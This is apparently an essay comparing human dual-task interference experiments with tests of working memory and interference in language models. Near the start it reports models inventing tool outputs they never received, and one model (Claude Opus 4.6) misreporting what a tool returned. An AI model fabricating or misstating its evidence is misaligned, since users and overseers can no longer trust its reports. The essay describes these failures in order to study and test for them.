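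Some models report results from tools that don't exist, much as models describe images they never received. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as what time it was in a named village, without providing any tool. Qwen2.5-7B invented a tool or its output in 34.8% of cases. After reinforcement learning that made it reason before calling tools, the rate was 90.2%. The same training without the reasoning step raised it only to 41.4%. In Qwen3-32B, switching on reasoning mode raised the rate much less, from 5.1% to 8.8%.

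### A question that copying cannot answer

In a good test of integration, the tools supply only part of what the answer requires. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* includes such a task. The model looks up a literary fact with one tool, finds the matching number in a table supplied with the question, and uses a code tool for the final calculation. When both tools returned altered results, average accuracy fell from over 98% to between 20% and 26%. The wrong fact always matched another row of the table, so the final number showed whether the model had used the wrong fact, the wrong calculation or both.

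A simpler version needs one tool. Suppose the user writes that a crate holds 12 jars, that 30 jars are already promised to customers, and that a stock tool gives the current number of crates. The question is how many jars are left to sell. If the tool returns 7, the answer is 7 × 12 − 30 = 54. The experimenter then varies the tool result and the user's text independently:

| | 12 jars per crate | 10 jars per crate |
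|---|---|---|
| **Tool returns 7 crates** | 54 | 40 |
| **Tool returns 8 crates** | 66 | 50 |

A model that copies the tool result answers 7 or 8, which is wrong in every cell. A model that has only the text has to guess the number of crates, so the two-source score from the disc test will be close to plain accuracy.

Three more runs help to explain wrong answers. The first gives the number of crates in the user's message to check whether the model can do the arithmetic, much as the disc test put the colour into words. In the second, the tool returns the final answer, 54, to check whether the model can at least copy it. In the third, the tool reports success but leaves out the count, so if the model confidently gives a number, it made that number up.

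The experimenter can also recreate the competition between 491 and 492 by saying in the user's message that there were 9 crates last week. The model can then work out 9 × 12 − 30 = 78 before it calls the tool. If it answers 78 after the tool returns 7, it has used the old count. The experimenter should ask the model to state what the tool returned, because a model that answers 78 and reports 9 crates has misreported its evidence, as Claude Opus 4.6 did.

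## The interference experiments in people that these tests copy

The jar question resembles a task that psychologists have used with people. Answering correctly requires two facts, and each kind of wrong answer shows which fact the person failed to use. Ken Cheng designed the original for rats in 1986, and Linda Hermer and Elizabeth Spelke adapted it for children and adults in the 1990s.

In the reorientation task, a person stands in a small rectangular room with one short blue wall and three white walls. An experimenter hides an object in a corner while the person watches. The person then closes their eyes and turns on the spot, changing direction several times, until they no longer know which way they are facing. Then they open their eyes and point to where the object is hidden.

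Suppose someone in a rectangular room faces the correct corner, with a short blue wall on the left and a long white wall on the right. The diagonally opposite corner also has a short wall on the left and a long wall on the right, so only colour distinguishes the two. But colour isn't enough by itself, because the blue wall has a corner at each end.

| What the person uses | Correct corner | Diagonally opposite corner | Other end of the blue wall | Remaining corner |
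|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Shape only | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Colour only | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Cheng's rats searched the two diagonal corners about equally, even though smells and differences in brightness marked the correct one. Children aged 18 to 24 months did the same in the room with the blue wall, but adults nearly always chose the correct corner. One difference is that adults can tell themselves "left of the blue wall".

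### Repeating speech while searching

Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson tested this explanation in *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition* (1999) by occupying adults' language with another task. In the first experiment, 16 students did verbal shadowing, which meant repeating a recording of newspaper articles aloud, word by word, as it played. Each student searched four times in the blue-walled room while shadowing, four times there with no second task, and four times in an all-white room.

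Without a second task, the students mostly chose the correct corner in the blue-walled room and split their choices between two diagonally opposite corners in the white one. While shadowing in the blue-walled room, they still favoured corners of the right shape, but they chose corners of the right colour no more often than chance.

The shadowing trials always came first, so practice might explain some of the later improvement. Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues reply that the order of the rooms had made no difference in an earlier experiment, but nobody in that experiment did a second task.

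Shadowing also takes attention and working memory, which people use to hold and manipulate information, so any demanding task might have had the same effect. To check, the researchers trained people to clap back a rhythm that changed every eight beats. To compare the difficulty of the two tasks, they had three groups of five other students search for an L among Ts while repeating speech, tapping a rhythm or saying "na" in time with it. The speech group was slightly faster and more accurate. None of the differences was significant, but with such small groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real one.

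In a blue-walled room, 16 people who clapped the rhythm chose the correct corner far more often than the opposite one. Another 16 who shadowed speech again divided their choices between the two corners. Clapping also significantly lowered the number of correct choices, but by less than shadowing did.

### Whether people still noticed the colour

Most of the people who shadowed speech seem to have noticed the blue wall. When the researchers asked them afterwards, 12 out of 16 said they had noticed it by the end of the first search. Several said they had tried to use it and couldn't.

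Such recollections are weak evidence, so Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues ran a version in which colour alone was enough to find the hidden object. They hid a sticker directly behind one of the two removable short walls. While the person turned with closed eyes, the experimenters moved both walls to a larger room and stood them side by side. All 12 people were shadowing, and the published percentages imply that 11 of them picked the wall of the right colour.

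In the last experiment they moved the walls in the same way, but hid a toy in a corner at one end of a wall, so people had to remember both the wall's colour and the side. The 12 people with no second task mostly chose correctly. The 16 who were shadowing tended to choose the correct side, but chose the blue and white walls equally often. Since the walls stood in a new place, people didn't need to recover their bearings to find the toy, so the difficulty of combining colour and side wasn't limited to people who were lost.

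The researchers then estimated how much harm to expect if shadowing impaired only the use of each fact on its own. It had reduced the use of shape by 2% and the use of colour by at most 8%, so they expected a combined loss of about 10%. The actual losses were much larger, which is their best argument that shadowing disrupts the act of combining. But the 8% comes from one wrong answer among 12 people. With 11 out of 12 correct, the true success rate could be as low as 62% (the lower end of the 95% interval), and poorer use of colour alone could then explain most of the result.

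### Language as the combiner

Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues conclude that people share several specialised systems with other mammals, including one for the shape of their surroundings, and that these systems exchange little information. Language has words for what each system represents, and grammar lets any of them go together. A phrase such as "left of the blue wall" can therefore express a relation that no single system captures. The researchers describe language as "a medium of representation in which multiple sources of information can be combined flexibly".

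Earlier work with children supported the same conclusion. Among five- to seven-year-olds, success at finding an object to the left or right of a coloured wall correlated with using the words "left" and "right" in conversation, but not with age, non-verbal intelligence or verbal working memory. The researchers acknowledge that this correlation doesn't show that the words caused the success, since the two abilities might mature at the same time.

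The philosopher Peter Carruthers made the idea part of a general theory. In *The cognitive functions of language* (2002), he defends a "cognitive conception of language", on which language has a direct role in thinking as well as in communication. He claims that language is the medium for thought that combines information from different modules, the specialised systems that each deal with one kind of information. He rejects the stronger view that all human conceptual thinking takes place in language.

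*In defense of language-independent flexibility* (Duval, 2024) describes the mechanism. The shape system and the colour system each pass their output to the language faculty, which builds a sentence from both. When the person says this sentence silently, the comprehension part of the language faculty turns it into a form that other systems can use for planning. If combining shape and colour depends on these steps, people should be unable to do it while their language faculty is fully occupied.

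### Replications with clearer instructions and a spatial task

In *Human Spatial Reorientation using Dual Task Paradigms*, Ratliff and Newcombe (2005) repeated the first experiment with 19 students. The original instructions had told people only that they would see something happen and should try to notice it. A second group of 19 learned in advance that they would have to find a hidden object after turning round, and had a practice trial.

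A third group of 16 received the vague instructions and a spatial second task. They pictured a block letter, mentally went round its corners, and said "yes" or "no" to indicate whether each corner lay at an outer edge. The table shows the average number of searches out of four. The last column, calculated from these averages, gives the share of choices with the right shape that were correct. This would be about 50% if people ignored the colour.

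| Instructions | Second task | Correct corner | Opposite corner | Other two | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | None | 3.32 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 94% |
| Vague | Verbal shadowing | 2.68 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 76% |
| Clear | None | 3.74 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 97% |
| Clear | Verbal shadowing | 3.48 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 94% |
| Vague | None (third group) | 3.56 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 95% |
| Vague | Picturing letters | 2.06 | 1.31 | 0.63 | 61% |

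With the vague instructions, shadowing made people worse at using the colour, but they still used it well above chance. With clear instructions, shadowing had no significant effect. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that combining requires language, and they suggest that some people in the original experiment didn't know what they were supposed to remember.

The instructions may not be the only reason the second group did better. Ratliff and Newcombe also varied the order of the rooms in that group, so some people had already solved the problem without shadowing, and everyone had practised it once. In one of the 1999 experiments, the experimenter tapped on the blue and white walls until people had clearly looked at them, but shadowing still had its full effect, so drawing attention to the colour is evidently not enough by itself.

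The spatial task impaired performance the most, lowering it nearly to the level in the white room. Ratliff and Newcombe take this as evidence that a non-linguistic spatial system does the combining. However, the difference between the spatial and verbal tasks only just reached significance (p = 0.05, apparently one-sided), and they didn't check that the two tasks were equally difficult. Still, the result shows that a mostly non-verbal task can badly disrupt combining.

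*Spatial reorientation* (Hupbach, Hardt and colleagues, 2007) reports a similar result from a second laboratory. Adults had to reorient themselves in a large square room, where every corner has the same shape. Verbal shadowing did not stop them from using non-geometric features such as the colour of a wall, but keeping track of frequently changing spatial directions impaired their reorientation.

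The size of the room may explain part of the disagreement. Shusterman, Lee and Spelke (2011) note that adults consistently rely more on landmarks in larger rooms and more on shape in smaller ones. In their later journal article *Is language necessary for human spatial reorientation?* (2008), Ratliff and Newcombe found the same pattern during verbal shadowing. In another experiment, children aged 17 to 24 months combined a landmark with the room's shape in a room with four times the original area. Children that young hardly ever say "left", so they were probably not relying on a phrase such as "left of the blue wall".

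Shusterman and colleagues point out that researchers have used the effect of room size mainly to argue against a separate system for shape, which is a different question from whether language helps to combine shape and colour. Some of the young children's success rates in other experiments were also only slightly above chance, so language could still improve them.

### Animals that find the correct corner

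Chickens, pigeons, fish and rhesus monkeys have all used shape and colour or other features to find a reward, though none of them has language. Defenders of the language account reply that these animals usually receive extensive training, while human adults solve the problem at the first attempt. They also suggest that an animal might find the correct corner without combining shape and colour, either by using them in two separate steps or by memorising what the corner looks like and going to the best match.

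These replies are reasonable, but they also weaken the evidence from people. If an animal can find the corner by matching a remembered view, an adult can too, so a correct choice doesn't prove that the adult combined the two facts.

Duval therefore turns to recordings from rodents' brains. Place cells are neurons that fire when the animal is at a particular spot. After the animal has been disoriented, these cells realign with the shape of the enclosure. They can also realign with a coloured card on the wall if the animal previously saw the card stay in one place while it knew where it was. The animal could judge its distance from the card by the card's apparent size, but this leaves a half-circle of possible positions. Duval argues that because the cells settle on a single position, the brain must have combined information about the card with the shape of the enclosure.

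Spelke disputes this interpretation, because the card's thickness or contrast might make it look like part of the room's shape. Duval answers that the card should then influence the cells as the walls do, whether or not the animal had seen it stay in place. Duval acknowledges, however, that both sources estimate the animal's position, so combining them is simpler than forming the thought that the shortest wall is red.

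If rodents can combine the two, their failures in the corner task need another explanation. Duval suggests that they fail because experimenters disorient them before every visit, so they never learn that the coloured wall is stable enough to navigate by.

### Combining facts or remembering an instruction

Critics questioned from the beginning whether the shadowing results support a general theory of thought. In a reply to Carruthers, Samuels (2002) argued that the reorientation experiments give no reason to accept such a theory. According to Duval, Samuels proposed that a non-linguistic system could combine shape and colour, and that shadowing could still interfere through that system's connections with language. But he left the details of the system open.

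Carruthers gave up the argument in 2012 and offered a simpler explanation, which Duval adopts. Adults form the sentence "It is left of the red wall", see that it contains everything they need, and repeat it to themselves as an instruction. Shadowing stops them from repeating it, so they fall back on the shape of the room. A child who doesn't know the word "left" can only say "It is near the red wall", which isn't worth repeating because it leaves out which side of the wall it is on.

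This account explains both the shadowing results and the correlation in children without making language the only way to combine shape and colour. It would also explain why clear instructions help, since people who know what they will have to find can prepare another way to remember it.

Hyde and colleagues (2010) describe a person without a full language who had difficulty with spatial terms, and conclude that language is important for combining spatial representations. But someone who lacks the words also can't repeat the instruction, so the case fits both accounts.

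Nedergaard, Wallentin and Lupyan (2022), in *Verbal interference paradigms*, reviewed 101 studies that used verbal interference and at least one control task. They found more evidence that people silently use language for memory and for reminding themselves what to do (self-cuing) than for integrating information across the senses. Repeating "left of the red wall" serves both memory and self-cuing, so the findings support Carruthers's later explanation more than his earlier one.

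### Designing an interference test

An interference test needs a non-verbal second task that is as hard as the verbal one. Newton and de Villiers (2007), in *Thinking While Talking*, had 81 adults judge what someone with a mistaken belief would do. Shadowing speech disrupted their judgements and tapping a rhythm didn't, but Nedergaard and colleagues report that this effect disappeared once the two tasks were better matched in difficulty. Clapping a rhythm also makes few spatial demands, so it is a poor test of whether combining information depends on spatial processing. It would be best to include both a rhythm task and a spatial task, and to compare their difficulty using many more than five people per group.

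The experimenter also has to show that people can still use each source of information while doing the second task. Hiding the sticker behind a wall showed this for colour. The equivalent test for shape would be shadowing in an all-white room, which neither Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues nor Ratliff and Newcombe tried. Shape scores from the blue-walled room are a poor substitute, because anyone who uses the colour successfully also ends up in a corner with the right shape.

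Every condition should include clear instructions and a practice trial, so that people fail only because of the second task. The order of the conditions should vary across participants. If people then perform almost perfectly under every second task, the problem is too easy to reveal interference and the experimenter needs a harder one.

Finally, the test needs a prediction about combining in particular. Suppose that people who lose track of the shape or the colour guess among the corners they can't rule out, and that losing one doesn't make losing the other more likely. Their expected accuracy when they need both is then

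$$P_{\text{both}} = P_{\text{shape}} \times P_{\text{colour}},$$

where $P_{\text{shape}}$ is how often they choose a right-shaped corner in a white room and $P_{\text{colour}}$ is how often they choose the right wall when colour is enough. Both measurements have to come from people doing the second task. Only a result clearly below the product is evidence that the second task disrupts combining.

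By this standard, the replication offers little support for a special effect on combining. In Ratliff and Newcombe's first group, shadowing lowered the share of correct searches from 83% to 67%, a loss of 16 points. That is about 6 points more than the loss expected from the separate losses in the 1999 experiments, and the standard error of the 67% alone is about 8 points.

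## How transformer attention differs from human working memory

A second task disrupts a person's thinking partly because it uses some of their limited working memory. Someone repeating speech aloud has little capacity left to silently rehearse "left of the blue wall". Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, store earlier information differently, so a drop in a model's score during a second task needs a different explanation.

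### How people hold information for a few seconds

In the 1970s, Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch investigated what short-term memory is for by having people remember irrelevant material while reasoning, reading prose or learning lists. In *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, Hitch, Allen and Baddeley (2024) recall that a memory load at the person's limit interfered moderately with all three activities, while a load well below it had little or no effect. Baddeley and Hitch concluded that working memory must be more than a single short-term store. In their model, a phonological loop holds speech-based material, which people refresh by silently repeating it. A visuospatial sketchpad holds visual and spatial material, and a central executive directs attention.

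Much of the evidence for separate verbal and spatial stores in working memory came from experiments in which people did two tasks at once. When people had to keep a stylus on a moving spot of light, they did worse on a memory task that relied on spatial imagery, but not on a verbal version of it.

Nelson Cowan places more emphasis on a limit shared by all kinds of material. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan, 2026) puts this limit at three or four items or chunks. A chunk is a group that a person remembers as one unit, so the letters I, B, M, C, I and A make two chunks for anyone who knows the names IBM and CIA. The number of separate items people can remember varies with the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives spans of around eight digits, nearly six concrete words, four to five colours and one or two shaded cubes.

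Psychologists disagree about what limits working memory. Memories may decay with time, draw on a limited resource or interfere with one another. Baddeley and Hitch originally assumed that speech-based memories decay within about two seconds without rehearsal. Later experiments cast doubt on this, and Hitch and colleagues now call the question unresolved. *What Limits Working Memory Capacity?* (Oberauer, Farrell and colleagues, 2016) compares all three explanations with the same set of findings. *The Capacity Limit of Working Memory*, from the University of Zurich, where Oberauer works, sums up the evidence as "probably not" for decay, "maybe" for a limited resource and "probably to a large degree" for interference.

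If interference is the main cause, a second task does harm through its content. In *Modeling working memory*, Oberauer, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2012) built a simulated memory that stores every item on top of the others in one network. Material from the second task enters the same network involuntarily, and the person uses any free moments to remove it.

### What a transformer keeps

In a transformer, the newest token's query gives each stored key a score, $s_j$, and the scores set the weights in an average of the stored values:

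$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j.$$

Because the weights add up to one, tokens compete for them, but reading a value doesn't use it up or change it.

| | Working memory in people | Attention in a standard transformer |
|---|---|---|
| What it stores | A few items or chunks | Keys and values for every token, in every layer |
| How long they last | Seconds without rehearsal, for disputed reasons | Until the software deletes them |
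| Does a new item displace an old one? | Often, once the person holds a few | No, while the context has room |
| Does the material need rehearsal? | Rehearsal helps, especially with words | No |
| Are verbal and visual material separate? | Partly, on Baddeley and Hitch's account | Usually not |

Transformer attention has a much larger capacity than human working memory. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) found that six open models could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, whereas people manage about seven. Reversing the digits was harder, and the smaller models became less accurate after 15 to 20 digits. Since these models could repeat much longer lists, their difficulty was in working out the reversed order.

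The last row of the table has exceptions. Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?* that vision-language models typically turn images and text into one sequence of tokens and process both with largely the same components. A few models, such as Llama 3.2 Vision, use separate attention layers for images. Even in a shared network, some attention heads may specialise in either images or text.

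Suppose the first 200 tokens of a prompt contain some facts and the next 500 contain a second task. Each token can take in information only from earlier tokens, so the second task doesn't change the keys and values of the first 200. In a person, the second task could have pushed some of the facts out of working memory.

The second task can still affect the answer. Its tokens compete with the facts for attention, and they can change the internal states of all later tokens, including those in the question. If the second task comes before the facts, it can also change how the model represents them. The model writes one token at a time, with a separate pass through all the layers for each token, so it doesn't literally do two things at once.

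### Where attention runs short

Competition for attention can be severe even though nothing leaves the store. Suppose one token holds the fact the model needs, and its score is 5 higher than the scores of $n$ other tokens, which are all equal. Its weight is then

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + n}.$$

The table also shows what happens if the needed token scores only 1 higher.

| Competing tokens | Weight with a lead of 5 | Weight with a lead of 1 |
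|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.0027 |
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 0.00003 |

With 100,000 competitors, the output is nearly all noise, although the needed value is still in the cache and a better query could retrieve it. The lead would have to grow from 5 to about 14 to keep the weight at 0.94. Trained models can produce large leads when the needed fact is distinctive, so they can find one odd sentence in a very long document.

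The right-hand column is closer to what happens with similar items. If a user changes a meal preference from gluten-free to Mediterranean, both values match the question "What is the meal preference?" The newer value may match only slightly better, and ten such close matches then interfere almost as much as 1,000 unrelated tokens.

A second limit is that each token passes through a fixed number of layers. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Hu and Lewis, 2024) gives the example of asking for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". The model has to identify John Lennon before it can look up Yoko Ono. If it identifies Lennon too late, the remaining layers may not be able to complete the second step.

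Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou proved a limit of this kind for a single attention layer in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024). The argument is short. Suppose a prompt gives the performer of each song and the home town of each of $n$ performers, with one token per fact, and there are $n$ possible towns. The last token names a song and asks for its performer's home town. With only one layer, the last token's query can't depend on who the performer is, because the token hasn't looked that up yet. What it receives from the list of towns is therefore the same whoever the performer turns out to be, so it has to include the whole list, which takes $n \log_2 n$ bits. A layer with $H$ attention heads, $d$ numbers per head and $p$ bits per number can pass on at most $H(d+1)p$ bits. If

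$$H(d+1)p < n\log_2 n,$$

the layer must get some questions wrong.

With 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the layer can pass on 66,048 bits, so the proof guarantees errors only for lists of more than about 5,300 performers. A second layer could also look up the town after the first had found the performer. We can therefore infer little from this result about two-step questions in a model with dozens of layers, though it illustrates why longer chains of dependent steps need more depth.

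Written reasoning adds that depth. Once the model has written "John Lennon", it starts again at the first layer for the next token and can look up Lennon's spouse directly. In a model with 60 layers, 100 written tokens allow up to 6,000 layers of computation in sequence. Several proofs show that, in theory, this greatly increases what a transformer can compute. They concern idealised models with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision, applied to problems of unlimited size, and some also assume that two classes of circuits differ in power. Dai and Fan (2026) point out in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* that the models people use differ from these idealised ones in training, numerical precision and architecture.

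Later tokens can read a cached state only in the layers above it, so only the chosen token gets from the last layer back to the first. This matters for images because a colour is easily passed back as the word "red", while an irregular outline may not be. Dai and Fan similarly argue that written reasoning can carry any running value that the model can name and find again, but not a count of identical items (exact counting collapsed at some length in all their conclusive measurements, across 205 models). People repeat words partly to stop them from fading. A model's cached words don't fade, but writing them lets the model do more steps with the information in them.

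### Do models fail memory tests because their memory is full?

Several experiments have nevertheless reported human-like memory limits in models. The best-known early experiment used the n-back task, in which a person sees a series of items and says whether each one matches the item $n$ places earlier. *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (2023) proposed that language models also have a limited working memory, based on how ChatGPT's performance fell as $n$ rose from 1 to 3.

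Hu and Lewis repeated the test with 24 letters per trial and had each model write down the letter it was comparing, which shows whether the model is doing the right task. Qwen 1.5 14B named the correct letter in only 9% of 2-back cases, but nearly all of its answers would have been right for 1-back. Gemma 2 27B started with the right task and drifted towards 1-back about halfway through. Llama 3.1 70B named the correct letter in 99% of 2-back and 93% of 3-back cases.

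After worked examples of increasing difficulty, Llama's same-or-different judgements were still 84.75% correct at 10-back. This overstates its success a little, because always answering "different" would score 67%, but Llama also named the exact letter from ten places earlier in 71.67% of cases, far more often than guessing would. The weaker models evidently failed at least partly because they misunderstood the task or lost track of it. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) later reported that nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were close to perfect on ten memory tasks, including n-back.

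Liang and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B a series of grids, each with an X in one cell, and asked whether the X was in the same place as $n$ grids earlier. The model did much worse when the grids were images than when they were text. Trouble reading the images probably doesn't explain this, because when asked where the X was in a single grid, the model was right 77.0% to 82.0% of the time with images and only 53.5% to 70.0% with text. With both formats, its preference for "match" over "no match" fitted the 1-back task ($n = 1$) best, whichever task it had been given. Larger open models also did worse with images, but the experiment didn't include the strongest current ones.

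### Old values that win over new ones

Proactive interference, in which old information makes newer information harder to recall, is a more serious challenge. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "tools", and then asked for the latest value of each. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates per category, which ranged from 3 to 400. Telling the models to forget the earlier values hardly helped, and their mistakes then clustered around the values just before that instruction.

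With the stream's length fixed, Llama 4 Maverick was right nearly every time when it had to track two categories, but less than 5% of the time when it had to track all 46, so longer prompts don't explain the whole decline. Larger models also resisted interference better, while the length of the context window made no significant difference. Since people with greater working-memory capacity also tend to resist interference better, Wang and Sun conclude that models have a similar limited capacity.

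That inference relies on a correlation that may not carry over to models. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, asked 39 models for either the first or the latest value in the same streams. If both questions drew on one capacity, models that did well on one should also do well on the other, but the correlation was only 0.21. OpenAI's o1 came first at recalling original values and 35th at recalling the latest ones. This isn't conclusive evidence against a single capacity, because the 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.11 to 0.49, and scores for original values stayed near the maximum until categories had over 50 values. All 39 models found the latest values harder to recall. In people, new material usually disrupts old material more than the reverse, though Chattaraj and Raj note that this depends on the experiment.

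Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, tested whether the models still represented the current value internally. When Qwen2.5-7B and a Llama model answered with an old preference, a linear probe still gave the current one an average probability of 84.8% and 82.2%, respectively. With shuffled labels, the figure was at most 6.4%. Of the attention Qwen gave to old and current values, the share on old values was 19.4 percentage points higher when it answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly.

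The researchers then increased the attention scores of the current value and lowered those of the old ones. Accuracy rose by 45 to 79 percentage points in five models, including from 5.42% to 81.35% in Mistral-7B. A separate program had to identify the tokens that held the current value, so the models didn't find it by themselves. But the repair could work only because the value was still available. The fix isn't universal, since a simpler version corrected only 13 of 491 such errors in Qwen2.5-14B.

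If human capacity limits come mostly from interference, these failures resemble human forgetting, but the main difference is their cause. People lose information when they do almost any demanding second task, whereas in Guo and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o and two open models with over 70 billion parameters made errors after 64 updates but none on equally long prompts without updates. A second task should therefore impair a model's recall most when the task's material resembles what the model has to retrieve.

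Newer models are better at giving the current value after simple updates. With 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an old one in 32 of 36 cases even after brief reasoning, while GPT-5 and a Gemini model were right every time. Newer models still make errors on harder records. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations that moved parcels and other items between 16 slots, and asked what a given slot held at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18, though the length limit cut off 9 of Opus's other responses. Both were right in all 40 cases when the prompt stated the final contents. However, each move depends on the results of earlier moves, so this test measures long sequential computation as well as competition between old and new values.

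### Mixing up the features of objects

The binding problem is the difficulty of tracking which features belong to which object. Someone who glimpses a red square and a green circle may report a red circle. Ku and colleagues relate such errors to parallel processing, which is fast but lets items interfere when they share features.

Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models Through the Lens of the Binding Problem*, found a similar pattern in models. The models could easily find an object with a unique colour among many others. When only the combination of colour and shape distinguished the object, they did worse as the number of objects grew.

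The image tokens remain available throughout, so a full memory store is an unlikely cause, even though this resembles the limited capacity of human working memory. The encoder may mix up the features when it processes the whole picture at once, or attention may pick out several objects that share a feature. Looking at the objects one by one should help in either case. Gemma-3-27B's perfect reading of single cards in the card-selection experiment fits this, although most of its trouble with the full grid came from the constraints.

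### Models and agents with a small store

The comparison with people fits better when a model can't keep everything. Some architectures, including state-space models such as Mamba, compress their whole history into a state of fixed size. In a simple version, the state is a matrix $S$, and each token adds the product of its value and its key:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}.$$

To recall the value stored under the key $k_i$, the model multiplies the matrix by that key. If every key has length 1, the result is

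$$S k_i = v_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (k_j \cdot k_i)\, v_j.$$

The first term is the correct value, and the second is interference from the other stored items. The interference is zero if all the keys are at right angles to one another, but 128 dimensions allow at most 128 such keys. If the keys point in random directions and the values are unrelated but equally large, the interference is on average as large as the correct value once the store holds 129 items. Oberauer and colleagues' simulation of human memory uses the same idea of overlapping associations.

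In such a model, a second task changes the same matrix that holds the first task's facts. Many versions also multiply the matrix by a number slightly below 1 at each step, so stored items fade. If that number is 0.99, 37% of an item's original strength remains after 100 tokens. Other versions remove whatever the matrix held under a key before storing a new item there, much as people are thought to clear out irrelevant material. Real models have many of these matrices, so their capacity is far greater than four items.

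Hybrid models combine both designs. Qwen3-Next-80B, for example, uses fixed-size states in three quarters of its layers and full attention in the rest. It was one of nine models that Wang and colleagues tested. All nine recalled 20 digits perfectly, while people recalled 6.88 on average. The full-attention layers keep every digit, so this result doesn't show how much the fixed-size states can hold.

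Designers can also build forgetting into an ordinary transformer. *Learning to Forget* (2026) describes a trained gate that removes outdated entries from the key-value cache. With the gate, accuracy was 99.5% after five updates and 97.0% after ten, and it fell further with more. The best alternative method reached 10.0% after five updates. This comparison may overstate the gate's benefit, because many ordinary models handle a few updates without difficulty.

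Agents that work for hours often exceed their context window. The software then replaces the older part of the record with a summary, and the agent loses any details the summary omits unless it can look them up again. Details of a second task can then displace those of the first, because both tasks have to fit into the same short summary. Images are especially vulnerable if the summary is in words, because once the image tokens are gone, the agent can use only what it wrote about the picture.

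Wang and colleagues tested a small store of this kind. The model read the material, saved notes under at most four headings, and then answered from the notes alone. Its scores became much more like people's, especially on digit span, n-back and word recognition, whereas telling models to imitate a person with limited memory had little consistent effect. However, what the models forgot often differed from what people forget. The limit was also less strict than a human one, because a model could copy a whole list of digits under one heading. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, cite evidence that models also predict people's reading times better when their access to earlier text is restricted.

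## Running interference tests on models

A second task can't push facts out of a transformer's key-value cache, but it may still make the model do worse. Its tokens may take up context and compete for attention. The task may also take output tokens that the model would otherwise use for reasoning, or some of the computation that the model does at each token.

| Second task | Example | What it mainly takes up |
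|---|---|---|
| Holding words | Remember "TIGER, RED, JULY" and repeat them at the end | A few tokens of context |
| Counting | Count how often "the" appears in the prompt | Computation at many tokens, since no single word records the total |
| Arithmetic | Work out 34 × 26 without showing the steps | Computation at the tokens before the result |
| Writing unrelated text | Copy out a news article before answering | Output tokens |

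The first three examples come from CogLoadBench, a test set that Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) describe in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*. Holding three words in memory takes some effort for a busy person but almost none for a model, because the words stay in the cache.

The timing also differs, because a person has to remember the words throughout the main task, while a model that gives the product of 34 and 26 at the end of its reply can answer the main question first and multiply afterwards. To make the tasks overlap, an experimenter can ask for a single reply that depends on both. If the main answer is yes or no and the second result is odd or even, the model could reply with one of four letters, each standing for one combination. The control condition needs the same four letters, because choosing the letter is an extra step.

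### Unrelated text in place of reasoning

Copying out an article is the closest equivalent of verbal shadowing. While copying, a model can't write reasoning steps such as "the disc is red, and red goes with K". It loses only these written steps, because the picture and the text are still in its cache. If accuracy drops, the likely reason is that the model needed those steps, and asking for an immediate answer would be a simpler way to find that out.

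The useful comparison is therefore between copying an article and answering immediately. If the scores are equal, the article did no harm beyond replacing the reasoning. A lower score after copying means the article itself interfered. The score can also be higher after copying, because some models can work on a question while writing something else.

Researchers test this with filler tokens, such as rows of dots, which carry no information about the question. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that early commercial models gained nothing when dots replaced their reasoning. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that small transformers could learn to use filler tokens, but only with training designed for the purpose. Many newer models benefit without such training. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* reports that filler raised Claude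 Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51% on mathematics problems it had to answer without written reasoning.

Brauer and colleagues found larger gains in open models. On small systems of equations, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31.1% to 61.0%. They also looked at the internal states at the dots. When the question asked for the sum of two elements' atomic numbers, they could read the first number at the early dots and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer.

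To test whether the model's answer depended on the cached states of the dots, researchers replaced them with the states from a different question. In questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", the other question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The model therefore used information carried by the dots.

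This makes results from forced unrelated text hard to interpret, because a model that seems fully occupied may still be solving the problem. It can do so even when it writes the filler itself. Kimi K2.5 produced the requested filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 45.8% when it counted first. Copying an article may leave less room for other work than counting does. Brauer and colleagues found that scrambled sequences helped less than orderly ones, by about 10 points on one task, but they didn't test ordinary prose.

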